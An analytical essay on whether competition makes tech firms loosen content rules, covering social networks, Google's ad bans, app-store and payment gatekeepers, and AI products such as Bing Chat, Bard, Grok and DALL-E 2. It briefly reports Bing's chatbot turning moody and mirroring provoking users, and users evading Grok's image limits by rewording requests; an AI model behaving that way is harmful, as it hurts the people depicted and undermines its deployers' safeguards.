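All three companies still ban child sexual abuse material. Meta's services sent over 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in the first quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The increase could mean better detection or more abuse, but it does not suggest that Meta stopped looking. American law makes it a crime to possess this material and requires companies to report what they find, but not to search for it. A competitor cannot legally attract users by allowing it, and hardly any advertiser would tolerate it.

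Bans on terrorist content also have legal support, since EU law requires platforms to remove such content within an hour of an official order. Where the law is less clear, Meta has loosened its rules on extremism. In March 2026 it said it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, only when it came with signs of a threat. Meta may also be enforcing its remaining rules weakly. When the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts early in 2026, Instagram removed 7%, according to Israel National News.

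Rules against spam survive with little help from the law because almost nobody wants to read spam. In the first quarter of 2025, Instagram acted on more spam after adjusting its detection, while Meta's enforcement decreased in a range of other areas. This matches the prediction of Madio and Quinn's model that platforms remain strict about material users strongly dislike, and suggests that Meta was not simply cutting costs everywhere. At X, Musk promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying", but Hickey and colleagues found no reduction in activity by inauthentic accounts.

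Users dislike scam advertisements as well as spam, but scammers pay platforms to run their ads, so a platform that bans both has less reason to enforce the ban on scams. Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. The European Commission nevertheless found that millions of scam ads had been viewed billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

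Pinterest, a site for collecting images, adopted stricter rules than its larger competitors. It banned weight-loss advertising in July 2021 and climate misinformation in April 2022. Its monthly users grew from 433 million in early 2022 to 600 million by autumn 2025, so the strict rules evidently did not prevent growth. But most people visit Pinterest for recipes, clothes and home ideas, so few would leave because it restricts arguments about climate change.

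### Enforcement in Europe and Britain

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act's transparency rules. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still contesting the fine in court, and the US government announced in September that it would support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

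On December 3, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Neither case concerns the speech rules that X and Meta relaxed.

Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to tackle illegal content since March 2025, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. In January 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X over sexual images made with X's AI tool. Like the European law, the act restricts illegal material much more strictly than lawful speech between adults. A platform can therefore drop a rule against lawful insults or false claims about an election more easily than one against child abuse or terrorism.

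## Search engines: advertising bans and chatbot limits

Google's search engine had hardly any rivals, while X, Meta and YouTube had them throughout the years in which they relaxed their rules. Google handled about 80% of US search queries in 2009 and 89% in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing, the second-largest search engine, never rose above 12%. If competition weakens restrictions, Google's should have lasted longer than the social networks', at least until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

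In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had monopoly power in search. According to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*, the court noted an internal study which found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Google also admitted that it changed its products without worrying that users might leave. A company in that position can adopt strict rules with little risk of losing users, but the same security lets it adopt careless ones, as O'Grady and Scott Morton argued about Meta.

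Advertising bans cost a search engine money even when it has no rival in search. Few people would stop using Google because an ad had disappeared, but Google loses what the advertiser would have paid, and the advertiser can spend that money on Facebook instead. The people whom the ban protects pay Google nothing. In the economic models, Google therefore has little reason to adopt such bans unless the law or bad publicity makes the ads expensive for it to run.

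### Online pharmacies

Google's handling of pharmacy ads fits that prediction. By 2003 it was on notice that Canadian online pharmacies were advertising prescription drugs to Americans, and knew that shipping them into the country was generally illegal. It blocked ads from pharmacies in other foreign countries but let the Canadian ones continue, and its staff helped some of the Canadian pharmacies improve their ads. Google also knew that many of these pharmacies accepted an online consultation in place of a prescription and charged more for doing so.

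Google began requiring certification for pharmacy advertisers in 2009, after it learned that federal investigators in Rhode Island were looking into its pharmacy ads. The certification came from a National Association of Boards of Pharmacy programme that includes site visits and does not certify Canadian pharmacies. In 2011 Google forfeited $500 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. The sum covered Google's revenue from the Canadian pharmacies' ads and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers.

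The investigation grew out of an unrelated fraud case. The suspect had fled to Mexico and advertised illegal drugs through Google while on the run. After his arrest he told investigators how he had done it, and they set up undercover websites to test Google's checks.

The Justice Department attributes Google's new rules to the investigation, so no rival was involved in the tightening. Dominance had not made Google careful either, since it left the gap open for six years and was handling four out of five searches by the end of that period.

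### Payday loans

In May 2016 Google announced a ban on ads for payday loans, which are small short-term loans at very high interest. Its earlier bans had mostly covered illegal or restricted goods, such as guns, drugs and counterfeits. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook already banned payday loan ads but many other large sites did not. Google was therefore giving up revenue that some competitors would still accept.

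Pressure from campaigners explains Google's ban on payday loan ads better than competition does. Rieke wrote in *Google was right to get tough on payday loan ads* that a coalition of advocates had worked with Google on the policy. His organisation, Upturn, had published a report on how payday lenders find customers online. Senator Merkley's office noted in *Google to Ban Advertisements for Payday Loans* (2016) that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, was also preparing rules for these loans. Google may have expected to lose some of the business anyway.

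Google's ban on payday loan ads took almost three months to have a visible effect. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Finally Drops Payday Loan & High Interest Loan Ads* (2016) reports still finding the ads on August 2, but not the next morning.

### Cryptocurrency ads at Google and Facebook

Google adopted its cryptocurrency ban voluntarily and then loosened it in steps. Facebook did much the same, which makes it possible to compare the two:

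| Date | Facebook (later Meta) | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Blocks cryptocurrency ads | Announces a ban |
| June 2018 | Admits advertisers that it has approved | |
| October 2018 | | Admits certified exchanges in the US and Japan |
| May 2019 | Eases its rules again | |
| August 2021 | | Admits registered exchanges and wallets in the US |
| December 2021 | Accepts 27 kinds of licence instead of 3 | |
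| January 2024 | | Admits certified US coin trusts |
| January 2025 | | Admits UK exchanges registered with the financial regulator |
| 2026 | | Extends access to Indonesia and Norway, demands a stricter licence in France |

The first easing looks like a response to a rival, because Google's terms of October 2018 were nearly identical to those Facebook had introduced in June (SiliconANGLE, 2018). But Google's *Update to Financial products and services policy (October 2018)* (2018) gives no reason for the change and does not mention Facebook, so the similarity and timing do not show that one caused the other. Twitter sold advertising under the same American laws and did not ease its own ban, so neither competition nor regulation can have forced the change in 2018.

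A recovering market does not explain Google's decision to relent either, because Bitcoin had by then fallen from almost $20,000 to well below $10,000, according to Fortune (2018). Falling prices may have made a ban seem less urgent, since fewer people were rushing to buy. But the boom may have encouraged both companies to make their 2021 changes, when Bitcoin was trading far above its old peak and exchanges had more money to spend on ads.

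Regulation best explains the later steps. Meta said in December 2021 that governments were "setting clearer rules" for the industry, as Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Relaxes Cryptocurrency Advertising Requirements* reported, though a company would rather give that reason than cite a need for revenue. Meta also had its own interest, having announced plans for a digital currency in 2019, but it had drastically scaled those plans back by the end of 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg.

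Google's changes support the regulatory explanation more strongly, because they follow each country's licensing rules. Under Google's *Update to Financial products and services policy (June 2021)*, an American cryptocurrency exchange that wanted to advertise had to register with the Treasury's anti-money-laundering office and at least one state, or be a chartered bank. Google has also tightened its rules when the law did. Its *Updates to Cryptocurrency Advertising Policy in France (July 2026)* replaced French registration with a requirement for authorisation under the EU's new cryptocurrency law. Google would have had no reason to make this change if it were merely copying a laxer rival.

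Both companies replaced part of their bans with a licence check. Perkins Coie's *Facebook Creates a Process of Review for Previously-Banned Cryptocurrency Ads* reported that Facebook's 2018 process still excluded initial coin offerings, in which a new venture sells digital coins to the public. Hundreds of these offerings had turned out to be scams, so the ban still covered the product that had done much of the damage. However, a licence check cannot protect buyers from a fall in price, so the new rules are weaker than the old ones in that respect.

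### The limits on Bing's chatbot

ChatGPT was the first product in decades that looked able to take searches away from Google. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, saw an opportunity. Search and news advertising on Bing had brought in $11.6 billion in 2022, compared with $149 billion a year for Google's search business, so Microsoft had much less to lose from an embarrassing chatbot.

Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot inside Bing to a limited group of testers on February 7, 2023. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, reported that within days users were sharing conversations in which it became moody or emotional. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* attributed this to sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes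 copied the tone of the person provoking it.

On February 17 Microsoft set a limit of five turns per session, a turn being one question and one reply. It then raised the limit seven times in 15 weeks:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 |
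| March 28 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft announced some of these changes on its blog, and its managers announced others in tweets. Users noticed the increase to eight turns before a manager confirmed it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023).

Microsoft did not mention competitors when it explained why it raised the chat limit. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, it said it made the first increase because many users wanted longer chats back. When the limit reached ten, an executive cited "steady progress with quality of experience", as quoted in Digital Trends (2023). In the post that introduced the limit, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft had already promised to explore raising it and estimated that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

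Google's chatbot, Bard, opened to some users on March 21. Five of the seven increases in Bing's limit came before that, so losing users to Bard cannot have caused them. ChatGPT was already available to anyone who found the limit annoying, but that is only weak evidence that competition caused the increases, because a temporary limit on a product in testing would probably have gone up anyway.

It is harder to judge whether Microsoft raised the limit too quickly. On March 13 the limit reached 15 turns (Neowin, 2023), the length at which the chatbot had run into trouble a month earlier. The model may have improved by then, but Microsoft was also loosening the hidden instructions that guided the chatbot. A manager wrote that a new version "relaxes some constraints" and had to be in place before the turn limit could rise (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*,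 2023). Microsoft's April description of its safeguards, *The new Bing* (2023), still listed the turn limit, which was by then four times the original. Without figures on how often long chats went wrong before and after each increase, nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much protection remained.

There is better evidence that competition affected Microsoft's general attitude to risk. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. The New York Times obtained the email for an investigation, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Schillace wrote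 the email after the Bing launch, so it doesn't show why Microsoft launched when it did, and the published passages do not discuss the turn limit.

The same month, Microsoft laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team, which had advised product leaders and documented concerns about the chatbot. Natasha Crampton, the company's head of responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

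### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had been more cautious than OpenAI or Microsoft. It announced the chatbot Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, and it offered a later one, LaMDA, to only a small number of people. These limits lasted more than two years while Google had no serious challenger in search.

Google's chatbot limits did not last long after ChatGPT appeared. Google's review council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks later. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, declared a "code red", and the company's founders returned to review its AI plans. A slide presentation from that winter set out more than 20 new products, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald. Google planned a faster review process for them, called the "Green Lane", and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI.

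The presentation lowered standards more for some products than for others. For a planned chatbot in search, where Google had the most to lose from a wrong answer, the company still gave priority to accurate facts and safety. For its other products, it aimed only to reduce problems such as hate and misinformation, not prevent them.

In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended blocking the launch of Bard because they believed the chatbot was not ready, according to people familiar with the process. Jen Gennai, who led their group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, the same people said. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added further risks to the review document. Google said that it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of these debates.

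This is the clearest documented link between competition and looser restrictions in the history of search. The New York Times, drawing on 15 current and former employees and on internal documents, attributed Google's and Microsoft's greater tolerance for risk to the success of ChatGPT. Some details rest on anonymous sources, and Gennai disputes part of the account of Bard. But the order of events is clear, and no new owner, law or cost-cutting drive explains why Google suddenly wanted to release a kind of product it had held back since 2020.

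Google changed its rules before it had lost any significant share of searches. When the government's antitrust case against it went to trial in autumn 2023, no witness testified that AI chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, although such testimony would have helped Google's defence. Even in 2025, after tens of millions of people had begun to ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine, no rival had taken market share from Google. The fear of losing share in the future was enough to make Google change its rules, as it is in Dwork and colleagues' model.

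### AI answers in search results

In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries above its ordinary results for American users. Some were absurd, including one that advised putting glue on pizza. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) described such failures as the unsurprising result of known flaws. Google released the summaries despite having named accuracy as a priority for AI in search sixteen months earlier.

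Google reportedly showed fewer AI Overviews after the public ridiculed them. In June, Microsoft delayed the broad release of Recall, another AI feature, over privacy and security concerns. Intense competition in AI did not stop either company from pulling back when a product attracted enough criticism.

Google soon resumed expanding the summaries after its retreat, and by May 2025 they were available in more than 200 countries and territories. Rival AI search services were growing over the same period, but that timing alone does not show that competition drove the expansion. Google may also have fixed enough of the errors to justify showing more summaries, and the wider rollout does not show whether it held them to a higher standard of accuracy than in 2024.

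## App stores and payment companies as enforcers

Google and Microsoft could decide how cautious their chatbots should be. Many companies have less freedom because they rely on other companies' app stores to reach customers and payment networks to collect money, and these gatekeepers set their own rules. When a gatekeeper holds every company that depends on it to the same minimum standard, none of them can win users by going below it.

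### How a gatekeeper sets a minimum

A social network that wants looser rules still has to get its app onto people's phones, and on iPhones that long meant using Apple's App Store. If it charges its users, it also has to accept cards. A card payment goes through a payment processor and an *acquiring bank*, the bank that handles the seller's card income, before it reaches a network such as Visa or Mastercard. Any of these companies can refuse to serve the social network.

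In the worked example from the economic models, after a lax rival arrived, the platform earned $850 million with strict rules and $864 million with lax ones. If the app store removed it for having lax rules, and removal cut its income by a fifth, or about $173 million, it would earn only $691 million. Even a small risk of removal could deter the platform from loosening its rules, because a risk of about 8% would cancel the $14 million gain.

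The store also changes what the rival does. If the rival has to be strict too, the platform earns $980 million by staying strict and $960 million by loosening its rules, so it would stay strict even if nobody checked.

The threat is weaker against a service that doesn't need the gatekeeper. People can open a website in a browser without visiting an app store, and a free service has no card payments to lose. The minimum also fails if the gatekeeper is unwilling to act against large companies or starts losing business to a laxer one.

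### Tumblr and Parler

In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr, a blogging network, from its store after child sexual abuse images got past Tumblr's filters. A month later Tumblr banned all adult content. The need to get an app into Apple's store can't fully explain the ban, although the interviewer in Digital Podcast's *How WordPress and Tumblr are keeping the internet weird* gave that as the reason Tumblr had to drop porn. The images that led to the removal were illegal and Tumblr already prohibited them, whereas the new ban covered lawful nudity. Tumblr's owner at the time, the telephone company Verizon, also sold advertising and may have wanted a site less likely to embarrass brands.

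Verizon sold Tumblr in 2019 to Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, whose chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, was more sympathetic to adult content. In September 2022 Tumblr introduced labels that let people hide, blur or show it. Mullenweg wrote on his blog, ma.tt, that users kept asking whether Tumblr would become a free-for-all again, and that it would not. In a longer post, *Why "Go Nuts, Show Nuts" Doesn't Work in 2022*, he agreed in principle with the old policy of allowing pornography but said that app stores and card companies were too hostile to it for Tumblr to bring the policy back. That November Tumblr began to allow nudity but not images of sexual acts.

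This case is more informative because the ban on explicit material outlasted Verizon's ownership. The limits set by app stores and payment companies can explain why the ban continued after the change of owner, while Verizon's interest in advertising cannot.

Parler promoted itself as a home for free speech and attracted users with light moderation. After the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, Apple gave it 24 hours to set up a moderation system or face removal, according to BoroPark24's *Apple Approves Parler's Return to App Store*. Within days Apple and Google removed the app, and Amazon Web Services stopped hosting the network. Parler then tightened its moderation to get back onto the iPhone. In April Apple told two members of Congress that Parler had proposed changes to its app and moderation, and that reviewers had approved its return. CBS News' *Apple To Let Parler Back On The iOS App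 Store* reported that the changes were meant to improve the detection of hate speech and incitement.

In its letter, which appears in Techdirt's *Apple Tells Congress That It Will Reallow Parler's App*, Apple also acknowledged that after the removal, people who already had the app could still open it, and anyone could visit Parler's website through a browser on an Apple device. Parler went offline because it lost its hosting.

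### OnlyFans, Steam and itch.io

OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, depends on payments far more than on app stores. On August 19, 2021, it announced that it would ban sexually explicit material to comply with requests from its banks and the companies that pay its creators. Its founder, Tim Stokely, told the Financial Times that banks including JP Morgan Chase, Bank of New York Mellon and Metro Bank had left it with "no choice", according to PinkNews' *OnlyFans U-turns on ‘explicit content’ ban amid fierce backlash* (2021). All three banks declined to comment.

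Six days after announcing its ban on explicit content, OnlyFans suspended it. *OnlyFans reverses explicit content ban after outcry* (Arbel, 2021) quotes the company as saying that it had received "banking partners' assurances". If that is accurate, the banks' demands were negotiable. OnlyFans' creators had protested, and the company would have had little to sell without them. A smaller site with the same content might not have received the same assurances.

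Steam, the dominant online store for PC games, gave way to similar pressure. The campaign group Collective Shout wanted Steam and itch.io, a store for independent games, to remove games about rape and incest. The group said it had contacted both stores without success. In July 2025 it wrote instead to the heads of PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other payment companies, according to Bounding Into Comics' *Valve Fires Back After Mastercard Denies Role In Steam Adult Content Purge*. Both stores acted within weeks.

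404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reported that Valve, which owns Steam, removed some games and told developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and financial institutions. Valve explained that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying other games too. It therefore had a clear reason to remove the games, since keeping them risked far more revenue than they earned.

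Mastercard denied responsibility. Valve replied that processors had rejected its policy of selling any game that was legal to distribute. It said they had cited a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Both accounts could be accurate if Mastercard pressured banks and processors but never dealt with Valve. In that case, a developer whose game has been removed has nobody to appeal to, because each company can point to the next one's rules.

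itch.io hid much of its adult catalogue from search, then began to restore the free part of it. Free games need no card payments, so this is what one would expect if the payment companies were the reason for the restriction. The episode also shows why a smaller and more permissive store could not simply take Steam's adult business, since it needed the same payment companies.

### Apple's store after Europe opened the iPhone

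Until 2024, Apple allowed no app store but its own on the iPhone. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law adopted in 2022, required it to allow others, and it began doing so in March 2024. Developers could then offer iPhone owners in the EU an app that Apple had rejected from its own store.

| Kind of app | Apple's own store | Other stores on EU iPhones |
|---|---|---|
| Emulators of old game consoles | Allowed since April 2024 | Allowed |
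| Pornography | Banned | Allowed |
| Malware and fraud | Banned | Banned, and Apple checks every app |

Apple started to accept game emulators about a month after rival app stores became possible in the EU. One of them, AltStore PAL, was about to offer Delta, a popular emulator of Nintendo consoles. The timing suggests a link to the new competition, but Apple made the change worldwide. It also had another reason to look more open, because the US Justice Department had sued it for monopolising smartphones two weeks before the change. The old ban had done little for users' safety. Emulators mainly worried game publishers, because people often use them to play illegal copies of games.

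Apple had a stronger case that its ban on pornography protected users, especially children, and it kept the ban. Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, said in 2010 that keeping porn off the iPhone was a "moral responsibility", according to RTÉ. In February 2025 AltStore PAL began distributing Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography, and advertised it as approved by Apple. Apple replied that it did not approve of the app and "would never offer it in our App Store", according to the Jersey Evening Post.

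The quarrel was about *notarization*, Apple's mandatory check on apps from other stores such as AltStore. MacRumors' *Apple Says It Doesn't Approve of EU Porn App* (2025) explains that Apple looks for malware, fraud and other serious dangers but does not judge the content. Apple had therefore cleared Hot Tub as safe to install without endorsing what it showed.

Apple's refusal to follow AltStore in allowing pornography apps is only weak evidence that a safety rule can withstand competition. An iPhone owner can already find pornography in a browser, so few would change stores to get it, while some parents may choose an iPhone partly because Apple's store has none. The Digital Markets Act ended the iPhone-wide ban in the EU, where Apple can now exclude these apps only from its own store.

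### Rules that protect revenue

Apple's guidelines also protect its income. Apple has long required most apps that sell digital goods to use its own payment system, and it takes a commission of up to 30% on those sales. It also restricted what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined it €500 million for those restrictions.

One way to tell safety rules from revenue rules is to look at which apps they exclude. A rule protects revenue if it excludes harmless apps that avoid the commission but allows harmful apps that pay it. Apple's pornography ban excludes apps that would pay, so Apple gives up money to keep it, although the ban also protects the image that helps sell its phones.

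Apple also has reason to keep visible safety rules because it defends its control over the iPhone by arguing that its reviewers make apps safer. In January 2026, US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján warned that Apple would undermine this argument, including in court, if it ignored sexualised images made with an app in its store. Competition law may therefore strengthen some of Apple's rules while removing others.

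### Google's checks on apps from outside its store

Android has long let users install apps from outside Google Play, a practice known as *sideloading*. Google has started to put conditions on these apps, and has not responded to them by loosening the rules of its own store.

Google's developer verification requires developers to register their identity with Google even if they never use its store. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) justified this with a Google analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. That comparison groups all outside sources together, so it may overstate the risk from a carefully run collection of apps such as F-Droid.

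Google's developer verification requirement for Android took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on September 30, 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google will begin extending it to the rest of the world in January 2027. The requirement applies to certified devices, meaning phones that ship with Google's services. *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites F-Droid's count that these are more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

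People can still install apps from unverified developers, but Google has made it slow. The phone's owner has to turn on a setting in the developer menu, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and then return to the menu (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). The delay should help against scammers who keep a victim on a call and rush them into installing something. Google also offers hobbyists an account that requires no fee or government ID and lets them share apps to up to 20 devices (Google, 2026).

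The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers must pay Google, accept its terms and identify themselves. It also argues that the change irrevocably takes away people's right to run the software they choose, which is an exaggeration as long as the slow route exists. To explain Google's motives, the campaign argues that openness used to be a selling point against the iPhone and that Google now feels secure enough to do without it. If so, Google could tighten its rules because it had little to fear from competitors.

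Verification establishes who made an app, not whether its content is acceptable, so a registered developer can still distribute a pornography app outside Google Play. But Google will be able to withdraw registrations, which gives it some power over apps that never enter its store, and it could add more conditions for registration later.

### Grok and the "nudify" apps

In January 2026, the senators warned Apple about X and its AI tool Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images of real women and children. They asked Apple and Google to remove both apps, but neither company did.

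In April, NBC News obtained the letter Apple had sent the senators on January 30, which revealed what Apple had done instead. Apple had found both apps in violation of its guidelines and demanded a plan for better moderation, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. It rejected the first Grok update as insufficient. It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. It later approved another version of Grok.

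MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) credits Apple with prompting the changes to Grok. The threat probably helped, but Britain's regulator was also investigating X that month, and Apple was writing to politicians who wanted to know why it had not acted. NBC News found that some users could still get similar images by rewording their requests.

Apple gave Parler a 24-hour deadline and then kept it out of the App Store for more than four months, but it never removed Grok. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes a suspicion that app stores are more lenient with rich companies that have large audiences, which critics had earlier raised about Meta's apps. Mullenweg similarly guessed in 2022 that Twitter and Reddit kept their explicit content because they were too big for Apple to block. The Capitol riot may have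 made Parler seem the more urgent danger, but Grok was producing new victims every day.

Apple's silence also weakened its standard for other apps. Developers of competing image generators could see that Grok was still in the store but not that Apple had rejected it twice, so they had little reason to expect enforcement against their own apps.

Apple and Google remove smaller apps that undress people in photos, but often late. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found 135 such apps across the two stores, using four accounts set up for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Parental controls did not keep them out. Both stores ban these apps and block searches for words like "nudify", but they rely on developers' own descriptions to set age ratings. Some developers add the banned feature after their app passes review, as three senators noted in November in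 Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026).

Apple tightened its written rules during a year in which enforcement repeatedly failed. Three days after the researchers asked it for comment, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and strengthened its rule against hidden features. Apple also said it had removed 28 of the apps before it received the report, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026).

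The stores usually take a share of what apps earn, which gives them a reason not to scrutinize apps closely, though it is unclear how strong that reason is. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from nudify apps, but the Tech Transparency Project reports that sum as the apps' own worldwide revenue. The project's researchers also searched for general terms such as "AI photo editor", so much of the money probably came from people editing ordinary pictures. The senators cite a narrower figure of over $100 million for apps that advertised on Meta's services as generators of nonconsensual sexual images.

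### The charge of private censorship

Critics object that a few companies can suppress lawful work without a court or a vote. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues that payment companies have long discriminated against sexual content and sex workers. It distinguishes between cases that campaigners tend to treat alike. Payment companies also pressured Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, some of which had been used to make sexual images of real people. Those images harmed the people depicted, whereas the Steam games, however unpleasant, had no particular victim. The restrictions on itch.io also affected creative work that many people were ready to defend.

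A banned app can often continue as a website, so the usual reply that a shop may choose what it sells and that customers can go elsewhere works fairly well for app stores. That reply works badly for card networks, because an online store that Visa and Mastercard both refuse loses most of the ways its customers can pay, and opening a website does not restore them.

Another argument for gatekeepers is that an image generator like Grok has little commercial reason to protect the people in its images. Apple can threaten an app with removal within weeks, while a lawsuit might take years.

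Governments can use the same power. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app that warned people when immigration agents were nearby, and Apple complied. ICEBlock had no Android version, but Google told NPR (2025) that it had removed similar apps for violating its policies. Developers can still offer such apps to Android users outside Google Play, but once verification applies in the United States, they will have to register with Google or ask each user to wait 24 hours.

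## AI rules on images, sexual content and minors

Apple could put pressure on xAI because people use Grok through an app. An open-weight model needs neither an app store nor card payments, so a company that restricts its own AI service may face competitors that no gatekeeper can hold to a minimum standard. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in 2019 and a more serious one in 2022.

### GPT-2's staged release

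In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It then released larger versions in steps. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the pauses as time to weigh risks and benefits before each release.

The delay did not stop others from replicating GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. By November, when OpenAI published the full model, other developers had already released larger ones. OpenAI still kept to its original schedule to show how a complete staged release would work, according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version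 already available (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale).

Competitors do not seem to have hurried OpenAI into releasing GPT-2. Some were also cautious. The company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of a similar model. But OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it had no customers to lose, and it had always meant the limit on the model's release to be temporary.

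### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI soon charged for, turns written descriptions into pictures. Before the launch, about 25 outside researchers tested it for dangers. They recommended that OpenAI block all realistic faces, both in uploads and in generated images, because people could use them for harassment, according to The Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022).

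OpenAI followed only part of this advice. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, said OpenAI could not learn to generate faces safely if it removed them, so the company told testers not to share generated faces on social media. During the preview it also rejected uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. A waitlist limited the number of users.

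| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 6 | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 |
| June | OpenAI lets users share realistic faces on social media |
| July | Midjourney, a rival with fewer restrictions, opens to the public |
| July 20 | OpenAI starts inviting a million people from the waitlist |
| August 22 | Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| By September 19 | OpenAI allows uploads of realistic faces |
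| September 28 | OpenAI ends the waitlist |

Stable Diffusion was free, and its code and weights could run on most recent consumer hardware, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted. It came with a filter for unwanted images, whose settings users could readily adjust, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The licence made users responsible for using the model lawfully and ethically. Emad Mostaque, who led the project, dismissed restrictions like OpenAI's as a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". Within weeks, people had used the model to make pictures of the climate activist Greta Thunberg in a bikini and "shot in the head".

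OpenAI gave safety reasons for both of its September changes. It told users that improvements to its safety system had made DALL-E ready for face editing. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes the company as saying that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives much the same explanation for ending the waitlist and mentions no competitor.

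OpenAI allowed face uploads four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release and ended the waitlist nine days later, so it may have been responding to that release. But it had already begun to loosen the limits in June, when it allowed users to share faces before Midjourney or Stable Diffusion had opened to the public. It had also planned from the start to add users gradually. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*, an earlier test version had also allowed face uploads.

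DALL-E's user numbers show no sign of a loss either. It had 1.5 million active users when the waitlist ended and more than 3 million five weeks later, according to Tech Brew's *A breakout year for AI art brings as many questions as answers* (2022). DALL-E might still have had more users without the competition.

Internal messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its leaders were worried about Stability AI. On October 1, 2022, three days after the waitlist ended, chief executive Sam Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a language model people could run on their own hardware "before Stability or someone else does" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He added that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

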